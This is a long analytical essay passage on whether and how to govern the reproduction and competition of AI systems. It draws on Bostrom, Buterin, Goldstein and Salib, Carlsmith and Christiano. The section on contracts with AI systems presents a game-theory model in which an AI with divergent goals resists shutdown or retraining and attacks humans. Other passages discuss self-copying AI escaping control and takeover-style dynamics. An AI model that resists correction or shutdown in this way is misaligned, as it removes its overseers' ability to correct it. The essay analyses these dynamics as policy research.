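Bostrom illustrated the danger with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made one with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences to themselves,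 a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Deterrence would not work on them, and halving their number would still leave 4,000.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to suffer devastation unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined this as a condition in which states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He counted an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

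He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability by their cause. Individuals may gain the power to destroy cities, as they would if nuclear weapons were easy to make. A few powerful states may gain a strong incentive to attack first. Many people may each do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster, as in a worse version of global warming. Or an invention may carry a risk that nobody anticipates, like a physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet.

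To counter the first danger, Bostrom considered "preventive policing" strong enough to intercept almost anyone. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimated that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The second and third dangers require strong global governance instead. He argued that governments could not safely wait for a clear warning before building such systems, because building them takes years and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. He added that countries had disarmed only to a limited extent, even though the nuclear danger had been well understood for decades.

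Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also did not recommend the tags all things considered. He accepted that global governance would create a single point of failure, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. This concern is consistent with Caplan's and Somin's views, and they differ from Bostrom mainly in how likely they think a black ball is.

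How much control AI evolution would require depends on which vulnerability it resembles. Value erosion through markets is most like the third, since many buyers and developers each make a small, profitable choice. Bostrom thought problems of that kind usually don't require universal surveillance, because governments can penalise the harm afterwards and tolerate a few offenders. A self-copying AI that anyone could release from a laptop would be closer to the first, because one offender might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An argument for total control therefore needs evidence of that kind of danger, not just evidence that markets reward the wrong traits.

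### Replies to the vulnerable world

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) objected that Bostrom had searched for new benefits of government while treating its costs as well known. He argued that if unfamiliar technologies can create unfamiliar needs for government, they can also create unfamiliar ways for it to fail. He was sceptical that small groups are becoming more destructive, since nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend. An update to the Overcoming Bias post quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked and found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Per dollar, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon scored about the same on an index of lethality, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

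The lack of a trend is evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but Bostrom worried about a sudden one. A record that ended the year before someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons would also have looked reassuring. The lack of a trend is also little evidence about AI agents that can do the work of a support team, since such agents did not exist in 2018. Hanson's other, more general warning is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawmakers who plan around extreme, unlikely cases often write bad rules, and here they would have to weigh one extreme possibility against another with almost no data on either.

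Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, accepted for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls. He replied that most dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered plague without universal surveillance. He argued that when many people invent at once, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or along with it, and that faster invention shortens any gap between the two.

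The first effect is modest. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one danger and one antidote, and inventors draw at random. If they draw one ball at a time, the danger comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it still comes in an earlier batch 45% of the time. Discovering an antidote also takes less work than deploying it. One laboratory can release a virus, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. And if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances, no antidote will be good enough.

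Tabarrok's second argument is stronger. He compared a global surveillance state to a powerful AI because people would have to ensure that either one, though much stronger than they are, kept serving them. Whatever its official purpose, such a state would first have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and find scapegoats. Many of history's deadliest events were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own people. A state can stay rich and powerful without preventing plagues, so it might not prevent them even if it had the means. He also expected careless bans to block antidotes along with dangers, and to restrain mostly the people willing to obey. For example, power companies would comply with an international ban on a cheap method of enriching uranium, but North Korea would not.

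This weakens the case for a world authority even for someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Whether the authority would increase the overall risk still depends on how dangerous the technology is. If anyone could make a weapon at home that nobody could defend against, even a brutal state might save more lives than it took.

### Defence without a ruler

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to avoid this choice. He first set out his position in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's similarly titled manifesto. He calls the position d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and choose the ones that do not concentrate power.

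Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrated this with a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, buildings filter it out, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak without anyone giving orders to the whole world. Buterin thought central authorities were often a source of risk themselves, and noted that during COVID the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

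Buterin acknowledged that his plan depends on defence being easy. He wrote that free and decentralised societies do well under that condition, but that when defence is hard, the likely outcome is a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. Bostrom had already argued that favouring protective technologies can buy time but cannot solve the problem if destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is fully mature.

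A hypothetical case shows how the plan fails. Suppose it costs $1 million to break into any of 1,000 laboratories, and better security raises the price to $20 million, more than most criminals can afford. If AI halves the cost of an attack every year, the price falls back to $1 million in a little over four years, and the laboratories need another twentyfold improvement. If defenders fall behind at even one laboratory, they may not be safe. Near the end of those four years, the people at risk would have good reason to accept a ruler who promised to stop the attackers.

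Critics told Buterin that superintelligent AI might arrive before the defences did, so he considered what he would do to slow it down. His first choice was legal liability for users, for companies that offer or develop AI, and for owners of equipment that a rogue AI hijacks, to give them all a reason to improve security. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

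This is an unusually narrow form of central control. The three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere, but they could not read anyone's messages, favour one company or decide what an AI may be used for. Each would hold a veto, so if each had an independent 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the annual chance of an unjustified shutdown would be 14%. Buterin called both measures temporary stopgaps, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

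D/acc is weakest against value erosion, since a firewall or vaccine can stop an attack but does nothing about a competitor that grows faster without attacking anyone. Buterin criticised e/acc for having no good answer to AI leaving humans powerless. His own answer is to build AI as tools, then connect people to them ever more closely until superintelligence is a combination of humans and machines. He gives no reason to expect these combinations to outcompete AI systems without humans. If they don't, selection will favour the systems without humans, however good everyone's defences are.

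### How much of this applies to a treaty

A world government was only one of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future, and an agreement between independent states was another. Somin praises some agreements of that kind, including the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization, which lowered tariffs without becoming a government. He argues that a few major powers can often solve a global problem among themselves, because each is large enough to know that the arrangement will collapse if it cheats.

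A treaty that licensed self-copying AI agents and left enforcement to each country would keep most of the safeguards in place. Its members could withdraw, their governments would still watch and compete with one another, and no single body would choose everybody's rulers. Caplan's argument about succession has almost no force against such a treaty. But Somin warns that global institutions that keep gaining power may become an undeclared world state. That warning would apply to an AI treaty if it gave one body its own police, a monopoly on advanced AI or the right to inspect private computers.

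Falling hardware requirements could push a treaty in that direction. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI now requires 10,000 specialised chips, and only a few companies own that many, so inspectors can visit them all. If the number of chips required halves every year, it will fall to about ten after a decade, and hundreds of thousands of businesses might own enough. Somin's small group of major powers could still sign the treaty, but each would need to watch far more of its own citizens to keep it. The members would have to let the limit lapse, rely on whatever defences they had built in the meantime, or accept the kind of surveillance Bostrom described.

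The political argument is therefore strongest against the demand for "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction, made in the press release from Szathmáry's institute. It is much weaker against licences, audits and a limit on the largest data centres. An advocate of limits can accept nearly everything Caplan and Somin wrote and still support those measures, but must explain how the measures would keep working as hardware gets cheaper.

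## Liberal institutions as an alternative to limits on AI reproduction

People can oppose a world authority and still want rules for competition among AI systems. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that free markets under democratic governments can manage advanced AI better than any new system designed for the purpose. Their argument is about institutions in general, and they discuss the copying of AI systems only at the end.

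Goldstein and Salib compare today's fears about AI with those of Karl Marx, who saw early industry pushing wages down and concentrating wealth. Marx concluded that capitalism would end in crisis and that society should replace it. Wages are now far higher than in his day. Goldstein and Salib credit liberal institutions, which produced both industrial growth and the welfare state, although nobody could have predicted the details.

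### Knowledge that only prices bring out

Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is tacit, meaning that they act on it but could not write it down. A tenant may not know what a quiet street is worth to her until she sees two flats at different rents and picks one. Goldstein and Salib point out that prices both combine information from many people and draw it out by making them choose. Better computers would help a planner combine the information, but would not obviously help draw it out. Hayek's more radical view is that the information doesn't exist until somebody faces a price and decides.

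An authority that chose which AI systems people may copy would have the same difficulty. A new model might score no better than the old one on any official test, but explain medicines in a way patients happen to follow. Clinics would discover this by trying the model, and would then renew their subscriptions. If the authority had refused to license it, nobody would have found out.

This is a good argument against an authority that picks winners. It is weaker against one that only bans dangerous traits, because such an authority need not know what each system is worth. Buyers' choices also reflect only what matters to buyers. When firms rented Sharp, the dishonest purchasing agent, their choice did not reflect the harm to their suppliers. Economists call such harms externalities, and Goldstein and Salib expect governments to handle them better in future because AI will make harm easier to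 measure and therefore to tax. AI should also make it easier for people to negotiate settlements with whoever is harming them, but suppliers cannot negotiate over misconduct they have not noticed.

Even a perfect AI planner might not do better than a market, because under ideal conditions a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, where any change that helped one person would hurt another. However, this kind of efficiency takes preferences as given. An economy of AI systems that wanted only more computing power could be perfectly efficient. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the link between markets and welfare weakens if pleasure, art or friendship matter in themselves. Anyone who fears value erosion believes something like this, so market efficiency will not reassure them.

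### Invention, mistakes and compromise

Markets also reward firms that invent things, and those firms replace the ones that don't. Everyone can use a discovery at once, so its cost per person falls as the population grows. A medicine that costs $1 billion to develop works out to $100 per user with ten million users, but ten cents with ten billion. A limit on the number of AI minds would therefore make future discoveries rarer and less valuable. By the same reasoning, a larger population would make dangerous discoveries more common and available to more users.

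Voters in a democracy can correct errors without knowing which policy is best. They only need to see that things are going badly, and they can then remove the government without bloodshed. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in a future that is harder to predict and in which a dictator might live for centuries. But elections can be too slow to protect the traits people value in AI systems. If AI lineages release new versions daily, a trait with a 1% disadvantage can almost disappear in less than 17 months, well within a four-year term. Courts and regulators can act sooner, but neither they nor voters can easily recall software that other people have already copied.

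Liberal institutions also let people with different values live together. Legislatures negotiate compromises, rights protect minorities, and the losers of an election accept the result because they expect to win another. An authority that fixed the values of all future AI systems could not offer the losers that hope. Goldstein and Salib add that open argument may improve people's values, since a group that avoids uncomfortable ideas also gives up the chance to spread its own. This improvement depends on true ideas tending to spread better than merely catchy ones. Goldstein and Salib do not rely heavily on it, because they think markets promote welfare even among selfish people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, assumes that a good future needs some powerful agents who care about good things.

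### Lock-in and a certain 45%

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. Their scenario requires a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power and plenty of advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious way for one to arise from a society with elections, separated powers and individual rights, because the groups that benefit from these protections have little reason to give them up. People who want a lasting bargain can already use contracts and laws, which bind for a long time but not forever.

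The historical point offers limited reassurance, since no earlier ruler could staff an army with copies of one loyal mind. But it does count against the most sweeping proposals for central control. Creating an authority with complete control over AI reproduction would mean giving it nearly uncontested dominance, the condition for lock-in that has so far been missing. Competition could also produce that dominance if one AI lineage defeated all the others.

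Goldstein and Salib also ask how much risk a society should take for the sake of an excellent future. MacAskill has recommended aiming for "viatopia", a society whose prospects are at least half as good as a guarantee of the best feasible future. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20% chance of working, and if it works it achieves half of the best possible future. Keeping markets and democracy achieves 45% for certain. The expected values are

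0.20 × 0.50 = 10% for the coup, and

1.00 × 0.45 = 45% for liberalism.

Only the coup could reach viatopia, but on average it achieves less than a quarter as much as liberalism. By this standard, liberalism would still be the better choice even if it guaranteed only 15%.

These numbers are invented, and treating liberalism's success as certain biases the comparison in its favour. If competition between AI systems instead has a probability *q* of destroying everything of value, the liberal path is worth 0.45 × (1 − q), which is still more than the coup is worth unless *q* exceeds 78%. But few advocates of limits are proposing a coup. They could propose a democracy that licenses self-copying AI. If licences reduced the value of success from 45% to 40% but raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 70% to 90%, the licensed society would be worth 36% and the unlicensed one 31.5%.

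### Contracts with AI systems

Markets and courts were built for humans and companies, so they would have to change if AI systems acquired goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposed giving such systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue over harm. The purpose of these rights is to protect humans, and the argument for them does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

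Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who discovers that the system has different goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable system has reason to resist. In the model that Salib and Goldstein use, humans and AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI will not help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose. A peace treaty would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

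Courts can, however, enforce small bargains. An AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, more than the 5,000 an attacker could seize. The AI also gains property and future business, which a court can take away if the AI breaks the law.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. Beyond a certain point, though, no number is enough. If δ is the chance that trade continues after each bargain, the expected value of trading is

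3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 99.94%. With one bargain a day, this allows roughly a 20% chance each year that relations break down, so the condition is not very demanding. Each side must also trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each, holding back pays only for a side that sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will hold back too. If trade is worth barely more than 5,000, it needs to be almost certain.

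Humans must also have something to sell. An AI may repair servers better than any person and still hire someone for $300 if doing so frees chip time worth $1,000 on other work. This comparative advantage can last however capable AI becomes, as long as AI is short of something humans don't need, such as advanced chips. If AI is short of energy instead, keeping humans alive uses energy it could use itself, and it would gain by seizing their supply. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if human labour loses all its value.

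David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that employing humans may become more trouble than it is worth. He compared human workers to twelve-year-olds, whom businesses don't want to hire even at a dollar an hour. In the server example, the AI would do the repair itself if managing a human cost it another $800.

The proposed rights do not include a right to reproduce. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems are so easy to copy that, with such a right, they could soon vastly outnumber humans and coordinate with their own copies, which might remove their reason to keep the peace. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy. They suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to record how they use computing power. They therefore favor decentralization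 in trade and ownership, but agree with advocates of limits that AI systems should not decide for themselves when to multiply.

*Personhood for digital minds is good* (Harsimony, 2026) is less worried about the number of AI systems. It argues that independent AI systems, with market rights and legal liability but no vote yet, would spread power and make it harder for a few laboratories or a government to dominate. Harsimony also believes that defence has the advantage over attack, so a few malicious systems would do limited harm. Whether power would spread depends on how independent the systems are, because a million systems with the same weights could hold separate bank accounts and still behave much like a single owner.

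### Elections that anyone can flood with copies

Cheap copying threatens elections more than markets. Parents cannot mass-produce children or control in detail how they will vote, but an AI developer might be able to do both with AI systems. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power would get the most votes.

If 100 million people in a country favour one party over another by 52% to 48%, a supporter of the losing party would need just over four million loyal copies to reverse the result. If each copy cost $50 to run until election day, this would cost about $200 million.

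*Liberalism Forever* lists several possible remedies, many of which would probably have to be part of a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them:

- deny the vote to AI systems that do a particular person's bidding, since that person already votes;
- cap the share of all votes that AI systems can cast;
- limit AI reproduction;
- require each new system to have randomly varied political views, or basic liberal values.

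Capping AI votes as a share of the total would stop AI voters from overwhelming humans, but developers would still have a reason to make more of them. If AI votes count for a tenth of the total and all go to one party, that party wins with only 44.5% of human votes. A developer that makes nine out of ten AI voters controls most of that tenth, so rivals would still race to make copies. Random variation in AI systems' views would make it harder to manufacture supporters, but it would also give selection more differences to act on, because systems whose views helped them earn money could afford more offspring. Requiring liberal values would let a public authority decide part of what AI lineages inherit, a mild version of what advocates of limits want.

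Much of the decentralist position still holds. The voting rules would leave companies free to copy, alter and sell AI systems. Each democracy could adopt the rules on its own, because an unregistered copy abroad cannot vote in its elections. Even a limit on reproduction would need to cover only the systems entitled to vote. This is far less than the worldwide control that Müller and colleagues want to stop AI systems from escaping.

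Liberal societies need at least some rules about how AI systems multiply. Applying any of these remedies also takes a lot of information, because officials would have to tell AI systems apart, find out who made each one, and judge whether it serves somebody else. Officials who can do all that already have much of what a licensing authority would need.

### Dynamists and stasists

Some advocates of limits also favor open competition, as decentralists do. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, described the dispute in two terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists want a world of constant discovery and competition, and stasists want a stable world that somebody controls. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees stasist thinking in the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, in efforts to keep dangerous technology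 in few hands, in the 2023 push to license the training of the most advanced models, and above all in Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance. She does not think concern about AI safety is inherently stasist, however, and she prefers transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors and defensive technology. She also values open-weight models, though she wants some precautions before developers release the most capable ones.

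Toner concedes to the other side that misaligned AI could destroy a dynamist future. She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so a world in which AI made all the decisions would not be dynamic, however inventive its economy was. A remedy that put all power in a few hands could also destroy that future.

One reply is that dynamism depends on a fairly predictable world. Postrel's rules include commitments that people can understand, enforce and rely on for a long time. In game theory, players who meet repeatedly under stable rules can learn to cooperate, but if the payoffs keep changing, they cannot tell whether keeping a promise will be worthwhile. In Salib and Goldstein's model, such upheaval would make continued trade less likely and so weaken the reason to keep the peace. On this view, a society can welcome more housing and cheaper energy, which change life in mostly foreseeable ways,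 and still insist on deciding collectively whether to build AI that is smarter than humans. This argument supports slowing the most disruptive changes, but it leaves open who should decide and how the decision would bind a country that disagreed.

### Whether citizens keep power when nobody needs them

Liberal institutions have never governed a society that did not need most people's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that humans in such a society could lose control of the future without any AI rebelling. In their account, once AI did most work better and more cheaply, states would depend on taxes from AI profits and have little incentive to represent their citizens. Markets would increasingly serve AI systems, which would control a growing share of resources and decisions.

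Goldstein and Salib answer that voters will demand redistribution because they do not want to starve. If the state gives ordinary people a large share of the income from AI, they remain the economy's main customers, and companies will keep producing what they want. The state also continues to depend on them politically.

Selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power, explains why. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend in a country of ten million voters. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader who needs five million votes can give each supporter only $2,000. If the same money would buy a public service worth $3,000 to every citizen, the elected leader does better by providing it, whether or not the voters have jobs.

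*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares a state that depends on AI taxes to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their people. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory behind this comparison originally applied only to states that get most of their income from abroad and need few of their citizens to collect it. Gulf governments own their oil, but private citizens would own the AI and could refuse to pay their taxes or threaten to stop production. Norway's government remains responsive to voters despite its great oil wealth. They argue that even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or seize it.

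That answer assumes that a leader who loses an election leaves office. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects unemployed citizens to become full-time activists who compete for larger state payments, and governments to try to escape that pressure. Citizens could use their own AI advisers to help them resist, but a government might allow them only weakened versions.

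Competition between countries makes heavy taxes on AI harder to sustain, because voters can tax AI companies at home but cannot make a foreign government do the same. Goldstein and Salib accept that such taxes would slow growth. If they cut a country's growth from 25% to 20% a year, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 25% would be more than twice as large after twenty years.

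Governments have also needed people to fight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems, and questions whether these systems would leave room for the human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. Disobedience also protects elections, because a president who ignores a defeat needs soldiers and police to go along with it.

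The threat of force is central to one standard explanation of democracy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites share power when they fear revolt. Elites grant the right to vote because it is hard to take back, whereas they could withdraw a promise of higher benefits once the danger had passed. AI police and soldiers might remove that fear. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents might demand redistribution themselves. The first reply relies on the same technology that Bostrom feared would destroy civilisation. The second gives bargaining power to AI systems, which might not use it on behalf of humans.

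Retired people are perhaps the best evidence that rights can outlast usefulness. Most no longer work or fight, yet democracies pay them pensions and count their votes. But the state still needs the taxes and obedience of the workers they live among, who expect to grow old themselves. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants have fairly secure property without full political rights. They attribute this security to the benefits of trade, which would not protect people who have nothing left to trade.

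The effect of liberal institutions cannot be separated historically from the effect of governments needing their citizens, because modern democracies developed while governments depended on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Most industrial workers could already strike by the time they could vote. Anyone who relies on liberal institutions therefore has reason to strengthen them while citizens still have that leverage. *Position* makes this argument for its tax, which it says governments should pass before they lose the incentive. Broad ownership of AI and human control of the armed forces would help for the same reason. Both could put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals did without them, so the military paper suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

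## Moral uncertainty and the case for many AI lineages

Liberal institutions let people live together without settling whose values are right. Doubt about values also supports an argument against approving a single design for AI. Nobody knows which values a powerful AI system should have, so an authority that chose one set for every system might choose badly and leave nobody able to discover the mistake. Many independent AI lineages with different values would spread that risk.

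Philosophers call this condition moral uncertainty. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on building AI that respects people's differing values, represents it with "moral credences", or degrees of belief in ethical theories. For example, someone might be 60% confident that only happiness matters and 40% confident that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Lizka (2025) argued in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* that people alive today are far from wise and should not use their power to bind future people, who cannot yet object. Decisions that many people make separately are less fragile and leave more room to explore.

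### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave this argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, they need a variety of opinions. He thought they also need "different experiments of living", because the worth of a way of life has to be proved in practice. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on custom, but everyone else could copy those.

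Part of this case is temporary. Mill thought diversity was good until people became much better at recognising all sides of the truth, so a wiser society might need less of it. He also valued individuality for its own sake, because people develop judgment only by making choices. An authority that chose everyone's values would deprive them of that practice, even if it chose correctly.

Mill allowed people to experiment only at their own risk and "short of injury to others", a condition that AI lineages may not meet. A commune that fails mostly harms its members, who can leave, but an AI lineage that turns out badly may by then hold resources that other people need and may be impossible to recall.

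Someone also has to be able to tell how the experiment went. In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Schliesser (2024) describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that Mill's own life was the model experiment. Mill was raised on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, fell into a depression at twenty, and came to believe that the theory had left something out. The experiment worked because Mill could feel that something was missing. If competition had removed all feeling from an AI lineage, the lineage would notice nothing wrong, and outsiders would see only that it was growing.

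Mill imagined automatons in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers, and he judged that replacing even poorly developed humans with them would be a considerable loss. His argument therefore supports variety among beings whose lives can go well or badly, but it gives no reason to welcome whichever AI system outcompetes the others.

### Ten lineages against one

Suppose an authority approves only one AI lineage, which has a 30% chance of having good values. If its values are good, the future is worth 1, the maximum, and otherwise it is worth 0. The expected value is 0.3, with a 70% chance of nothing.

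If the same resources are divided among ten lineages, each with an independent 30% chance of being good, then on average three of them are good. The expected value is still 0.3 if value is proportional to the resources that good lineages hold. But the chance that all ten fail is only about 3%, and the chance that all ten are good is about six in a million.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how value grows with resources:

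| | One lineage | Ten independent lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nothing | 70% | 3% |
| Expected value if proportional to good lineages' share | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected value if it grows as the square root of that share | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Expected value if it grows as the square of that share | 0.30 | 0.11 |

On the square-root scale, a tenth of the world's resources yields about a third of the possible value. This scale suits someone who mainly wants a flourishing civilisation to exist somewhere and cares less about its size, which gives them a reason to hedge across several designs. A utilitarian who thinks ten happy galaxies are ten times as good as one has no such reason. The square scale suits someone who thinks one slave-holding society would spoil an otherwise good world, and who would therefore rather gamble on a single design.

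These figures hold only if bad lineages merely waste their share. If each bad lineage also has a 10% chance of destroying everything, the ten lineages are worth about 0.16 on the proportional scale. Even on the square-root scale they are worth only 0.27, slightly less than the single design. A decentralist who relies on hedging therefore also needs good defences, or some way to keep the most destructive lineages out.

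Diversity could benefit even the utilitarian if lineages learn from one another, as Mill hoped people would. Suppose that whenever at least one lineage turns out well, half of the resources held by the others pass to lineages that copy it. The expected value on the proportional scale then rises from 0.30 to about 0.64. But this requires the others to copy what is good. If they copy whatever grows fastest, the exchange of ideas spreads the same traits that selection would.

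An authority could reply that it can hedge within a single design. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes AI systems that represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs between them. Anthropic already takes a related approach with its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote that by good values they mean ethical care combined with practical wisdom, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They also expect to revise the document as they learn more.

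A single system that takes moral doubt seriously would be safer than one that is certain of a mistaken theory, but its doubt would protect less well against faulty training. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values despite their intentions, which is one reason they want humans to be able to correct it. If every AI system came from one approved design, the same flaw might appear in all of them, including the systems people used to look for it.

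### Common origins and common customers

The 3% figure assumes that the lineages are independent, but even those owned by rival companies may not be. Developers train on much of the same human writing, borrow one another's methods and sometimes build on the same open-weight model. Anthropic's document shapes all of its general-access Claude models, and anyone may reuse it for any purpose without permission. If ten developers adopted it, customers would be choosing among ten suppliers that mostly shared the same statement of values.

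Suppose there is an even chance that a common source determines the values of all ten lineages, making them all good or all bad. The chance of ending up with nothing then rises from 3% to 36%, and the value on the square-root scale falls from 0.53 to 0.41. This is still better than a single design, but adding more lineages would barely help. Even a thousand would leave a 35% chance of ending up with nothing if the chance of a common source stayed the same.

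Lineages that start out different can also become alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. It identifies people's influence on one another and the pull of an AI system's constitution as two routes to a "normative monoculture." Values that become fixed at highly connected points in a social network spread disproportionately to everyone else. A very popular AI model could occupy such a point without any government's approval.

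Market pressure has a similar effect. Ten companies may begin with different ideas about what an assistant should care about, but if customers of all ten reward flattery, every lineage will be pushed to flatter. A recession or an arms race could push all of them to cut the same costs in the same year. Lineages exposed to the same pressures are a weaker hedge because they can all fail together.

Central control makes the problem worse if it means one design for everybody. But a regulator could protect independence, for instance by limiting how many products rely on one base model or by funding lineages with few customers. The hedging argument supports such measures, although many decentralists would dislike them.

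### Locusts and the strategy-stealing reply

Selection can undo the hedge even if the lineages stay independent. If the good lineages have the 1% disadvantage per generation from the earlier example, their expected share shrinks from 30% to about 0.3% after 500 generations. On the square-root scale, the ten lineages are then worth about 0.05. They fall below the single design's 0.30 after roughly 140 generations, assuming the authority can keep its approved lineage from competing or drifting.

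Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's document, has asked whether good values can survive such competition. He sets aside the loss of human jobs, because AI systems could compete on people's behalf. A ruthlessly efficient AI could earn resources for its owner to spend on inefficient things, just as a security guard can protect someone's children without loving them. He is also fairly hopeful about arms races and other contests that leave every participant worse off, since all would gain from agreeing to stop.

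He worries most about values with a built-in advantage. His example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn it all to travel 1% faster to the next. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would sign a treaty against this, because burning galaxies would leave it with fewer paperclips. A locust would refuse to sign because it wants to burn them.

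*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives the standard reply. It assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that a player's opponent cannot have a winning strategy, because the player could use it first. If the assumption is right, a good lineage could save, invest and expand exactly as its rivals do, then spend what it gained on art and friendship once the competition was over. The 1% cost would disappear, and the good lineages would keep their 30%.

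This works only if a lineage can postpone what its values require. People need food and air throughout the competition, so a lineage that protects them always carries a burden its rivals avoid. A lineage that refuses to lie must refuse in every negotiation. If the winning strategy relies on suffering workers, copying it does harm immediately, and if it uses up every resource, copying it leaves nothing for later. Carlsmith also notes that competition constantly rewards agents that come to value growth for its own sake. A good lineage that pursued only growth for 500 generations might lose the values it had planned to act on afterward.

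In a discussion under Christiano's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy they cannot understand. Christiano answered that users do not need to understand the strategy, because they could ask their AI to gather flexible influence and make sure they stay in control of it. He thought people who care less about the distant future would lose some influence over it, but only once.

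A single loss does much less damage than a repeated one. If the good lineages lost half their resources at the start and then grew as fast as the others, their share would fall from 30% to 18% and stay there. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

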